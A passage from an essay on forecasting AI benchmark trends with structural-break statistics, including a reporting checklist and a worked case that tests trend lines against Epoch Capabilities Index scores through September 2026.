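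They simulate outcomes with no new break, one break or several, drawing new parameters after each break, and weight the results by the probability of each case. The new regimes get more weight as the forecast target moves further ahead.

They applied the method to monthly interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills and found evidence of six breaks between 1947 and 1997. Forecasts made at the end of 1997 for the next 60 months had a root mean squared error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for forecasts from the full sample, 2.00 from a five-year moving window and 2.04 from down-weighted data. For 2001 and 2002, after another apparent break, about two thirds of the outcomes fell in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution that assumed no new break, while none fell in the outer 10% of the distribution that allowed for one.

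All 60 forecasts came from a single origin, and one long fall in interest rates accounts for much of the difference. The result therefore illustrates overconfident intervals well but is weak evidence that the method reduces average error elsewhere. Averaging over the number of past breaks changed almost nothing in this application, so what mattered was allowing for future breaks.

AI trends have had too few breaks for this approach. Epoch AI's hinge is one break in four years of ECI data. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, that gives a 95% interval for the rate of roughly 0.006 to 1.4 breaks a year. The forecaster therefore has to choose the probability of a break by judgement, state it, and show how the forecast interval changes with it.

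Suppose there is a probability p each year that the slope changes by s points a year, up or down with equal chance, at a random time during the year. The change lasts until the target date, H years ahead. It then adds

p·s²·H³/3

to the forecast variance. The cube arises because a longer forecast leaves more time for a change to occur and more time for its effect to accumulate. The next table uses p = 20% and s = 6 points a year, and extends the forecast from the same 16-model series with a known scatter.

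| Years ahead | Chance of at least one new change | 95% interval without new changes | 95% interval with new changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | ±4.7 points | ±5.7 points |
| 2 | 36% | ±6.2 points | ±11.7 points |
| 3 | 49% | ±7.8 points | ±19.0 points |

Allowing for a possible change in trend widens the forecast interval modestly at one year, but makes it almost two and a half times as wide at three years, when the quality of the original fit hardly matters. The intervals come from the full mixture of outcomes because multiplying the standard deviation by 1.96 would make the three-year interval more than a point too narrow on each side.

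### Future compute and named events

A forecast from a compute trend also needs a range for future compute. If the score rises b points with each tenfold increase in compute, then uncertainty about compute adds roughly

b² × variance of future log10 compute

to the forecast variance, provided that errors in the compute forecast are unrelated to errors in the line. Suppose the forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold a year, or 0.70 tenfold steps, with a standard deviation of 0.15 steps in the average rate. After two years, the uncertainty is 0.30 steps. In the earlier example of omitted algorithmic progress, b was 21.5 if slower compute growth also slowed algorithms and 10.7 if it did not. The added error is therefore about 6.5 points in the first case and 3.2 in the second. It is worth reporting both.

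In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If horizons have been doubling every seven months and the growth of log compute falls by a third, the doubling time rises to 10.5 months. Simulating many compute paths gives a range of dates for each milestone. The slowdown causes longer delays for milestones with longer horizons or higher reliability, because models reach them later, after more growth at the slower rate.

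The yearly probability of a break is easier to challenge if the forecaster names the events behind it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists several that could change the slope of time horizons. Training models to act as agents could keep raising growth or give a one-time gain. Limits on compute would slow growth, though more investment in algorithms might offset part of this. Automating AI research would speed up growth, and the paper predicts substantial automation once horizons reach tens of hours. Greater use of compute at inference could also affect the slope.

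For each event, the forecaster should give a probability, a direction, a size and an observable sign that it has begun, such as a fall in announced spending on chips. The upward and downward risks need not balance. If a rise of 6 points a year has a 15% yearly chance and an equal fall has a 5% chance, the central forecast two years ahead should move up by 1.2 points, and the interval should extend further up than down.

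### A reporting checklist

1. **Data:** Name the performance measure, its scale and edition, the rule for including models, and the source and quality of any compute figures.
2. **What was tested:** State the null hypothesis and whether the alternative was a jump, a hinge or a fresh line.
3. **Search:** Give the number of break dates, trend shapes and versions of the data tried. Say whether the p-value accounts for all of them.
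4. **Size and date:** Report the estimated change with its interval and list the dates that fit nearly as well.
5. **Power:** State the smallest change that would alter the decision at hand and how often the test would detect it.
6. **Window:** Explain how much weight old models received, whether that choice came before the results, and what the full-sample, post-break and averaged forecasts would have been.
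7. **Scores by origin:** Publish each forecast, outcome and error separately for every origin and horizon. Mark overlapping periods and any information that was unavailable at the time.
8. **Rival forecasts:** Score at least the last value, the last value plus average growth, and a single fitted line on the same outcomes.
9. **Interval:** Show separately how much comes from scatter, parameter error, the break date and possible new breaks. Give the assumed yearly probability and size of a new break.
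10. **Compute and events:** For a compute trend, publish the assumed range of compute growth. For any trend, list the events that would change the slope and the date on which the forecaster will next review them.

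## A worked case with the Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scored 167 on ECI. In August 2025, a straight line through every record since GPT-4 would have predicted 162 for that date, and a line through only the records since the first reasoning models would have predicted 167. In December 2024, the same two methods would have predicted 152 and 185. The trend had already changed by then, but there were too few records since the change to fit a useful line.

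### The records, and date in place of compute

The scores come from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, the last before Astra.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
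| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 146.4 | 144.2–147.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
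| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |

Epoch AI's own list includes only one record per release date. The table also includes o1-preview and o4-mini, which each outscored every earlier model but came out on the same day as a model that scored even higher.

The regressor is release date because Epoch AI's model table gives no training compute for the four closed models that set records in the first half of 2026. A line fitted to date gives the same forecasts as one fitted to log compute if log compute rose at a constant rate across the models in the sample and keeps doing so until the target date.

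That condition probably fails here. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a 1.3-fold rise in 15 months followed by a 2.4-fold rise in 14. The estimates are rough, and GPT-5's interval runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The lines below therefore show progress over time but are not a reliable measure of the return to extra compute.

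### June 2024: five records

The line through the first five records rises 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of 131 for GPT-5's release date. GPT-5 scored almost 19 points higher, far outside the line's 95% interval of 124 to 138. The line predicts 134 for Astra's date.

Without GPT-4, the slope is 11.5 points a year and the predicted score at GPT-5's release date is 143, only 7 points too low. But a forecaster in June 2024 would have needed a reason to drop GPT-4, and the remaining four records covered less than four months.

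A break test could not supply that reason. Chow's test needs at least six records if each side of the break must have three, and this series has fewer. Ignoring that rule and splitting the series after Claude 3 Opus would have given an F of about 900, while splitting it one model later would have given about 4. The 5% critical value is about 200 in both cases. The first F is so large only because the last three scores happen to lie within 0.05 points of a straight line, even though the intervals for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are each about 6 points wide.

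### December 2024: a clear break and two poor forecasts

After o1's release, a line through all eight records rises 8.6 points a year and predicts 152 for Astra's date, which is 15 points too low. A line through the three reasoning models rises 24.6 points a year and predicts 185, which is 18 points too high.

At this point, the stability test clearly rejects a constant trend. Chow's F for a break in September 2024 is 37, against a 5% critical value of 6.9 for a date fixed in advance. Even so, discarding the older records would not have improved the forecast. The three newer models have only two release dates between them, 96 days apart, and the forecast extends their line by another 625 days. The 95% interval from that line is 115 to 254. A single line fitted to all the records gives a narrower interval, 132 to 171, which includes the outcome.

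A hinge in September 2024 does much worse, with a forecast of 206. The September models scored about 7 points above the old trend, and the hinge turns much of that jump into a steeper slope.

The average of 152 and 185 is 168, about a point from Astra's score. That was luck, since there was no reason in December to expect the two errors to nearly cancel. With Boot and Pick's weights, the newer line would have counted for 92% and the forecast would have been 182. A simple benchmark, the last score plus average past growth, gives 159, which is 8 points too low but closer than either fitted line.

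The ranking of the two lines also depends on the minor choice of whether to include o1-preview. Without it, as in Epoch AI's list, the forecasts become 151 and 182, and the newer line is slightly better.

### August 2025: enough new records

By the time GPT-5 appeared, there were eight records on the later side of the break. One line through all 13 records leaves a residual sum of squares of 150.6. Separate lines for the first five and the last eight leave 11.9, so

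F = [(150.6 − 11.9)/2] / (11.9/9) ≈ 53

The 5% critical value for a date fixed in advance is 4.26.

The next table gives the forecasts of Astra's score at each origin from December 2024. The last column is the standard error from estimating the newer line alone, assuming scores scatter around it by 1.1 points, as they did up to August 2025.

| Latest record | Line through all records | Line since o1-preview | Records in newer line | Estimation error of newer line |
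|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 151.8 | 184.8 | 3 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 155.7 | 168.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | 160.3 | 169.8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 161.1 | 168.0 | 7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 161.9 | 167.0 | 8 | 1.9 |

The newer line's forecast fell by 16 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, because that one model extended the period covered by the newer records from three months to more than six. From then on, the newer line forecast Astra's score better at every origin. Its success in March was still due in large part to chance, since with four records its 95% interval was about 27 points on either side.

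By August, the interval had narrowed to 162 to 172. The line through all the records had an interval of 151 to 173, about twice as wide, because the break added to the scatter around it. Its slope had risen to 12.6 points a year as newer models entered the sample, so a forecaster who never modelled the break would still have corrected much of the original error by refitting.

The test statistic is a poor measure of how much the newer line improves the forecast. F was far above its critical value in both December and August, but the newer line's estimation error fell by four fifths between those two months.

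### Seven more outcomes for the August forecasts

One exact forecast is weak evidence that a trend line predicts well. The two August lines also give forecasts for the seven other records between GPT-5 and Astra on Epoch AI's list. The errors below are the outcome minus the forecast, in ECI points.

| Later record | Release date | ECI | Error, all 13 records | Error, records since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
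| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | +2.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | +3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | +5.1 | 0.0 |
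| Square root of MSFE | | | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The line through all the records was closer for three of the first four models. Its slope was too low, but that error had little time to accumulate. After February 2026, the newer line was closer every time. A forecaster who scored both lines six months after the origin, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight trends, could easily have preferred the line through all the records, which did worse over the full year.

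An equal average of the two lines also has a typical error of 1.5 points over the eight outcomes. It was closer than the newer line on the early outcomes and further off on the later ones. For Astra alone, the newer line has no error and the average is off by 2.6 points, so the choice of target affects which method appears more accurate.

Epoch AI's own line through its 13 reasoning records, the last from June 2026, gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. That is 1.7 points too low, even though the line uses ten more months of data than the August forecast. The newer line's perfect result in August was therefore also partly luck. That August forecast would be one point off if compared with the score of 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

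### How much hindsight helped

The calculation places the break at the arrival of reasoning models, whose importance was clearer later than it was in September 2024. A forecaster can check whether this hindsight matters by searching for the break date instead. A search in August 2025, with at least three records on each side and same-day releases kept together, would have covered six possible dates. September 2024 has the largest F, at 53, and the next largest is 38, so the search would have found the same break.

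A search in December 2024 would have put the break earlier, between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with an F of 110. A line through the five records from GPT-4o onwards predicts 184 for Astra's date, close to the 185 predicted from the three reasoning models. Knowing the right break date would not have made the December forecast accurate.

The type of break mattered more. A hinge in September 2024 forecasts 173 for August 2025, which is 6 points too high and slightly worse than ignoring the break. The forecaster could have seen the jump without hindsight, because the hinge's residual sum of squares on the fitted data is 75, against 12 for two separate lines.

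None of these forecasts could have been made in 2024, because Ho and colleagues published the method behind ECI only in 2025. Even the August 2025 forecast uses scores that Epoch AI re-estimated a year later. Epoch AI's edition with data to December 2025 allows a partial check. Using its scores and dates for the eight newer records raises the forecast for Astra from 167.0 to 167.4.

The earlier part of the series changes more between editions. The December 2025 edition has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 edition splits it into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. In the December 2025 edition, Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore set a record in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never held one. The older entry is also among the 17 records Epoch AI used to estimate its April 2024 hinge, and may have made that estimate earlier.

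Revisions can change the outcomes too. In Epoch AI's model table, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so it is not a record. The September edition puts it almost a point ahead. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and the current frontier 174. Newer models could explain the frontier score, but not the GPT-4 score, which is 4 points lower than in Epoch AI's September edition.

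The F statistics also overstate the evidence, because the records are not independent. OpenAI made seven of the eight newer records, and several of those models are closely related. Removing o1-preview and o4-mini, one from each same-day pair, lowers F only from 53 to 50 and gives August forecasts of 161 and 165. It does not remove the wider dependence between models from one developer, so the bootstrap described earlier would be a better test.

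This case covers only one index over one period, with a single large break. The newer line was closer to Astra's score because the faster trend continued for another year after August 2025. If progress had slowed again in early 2026, the line through all 13 records could have been closer, even though F would still have been 53 on the day of the forecast.
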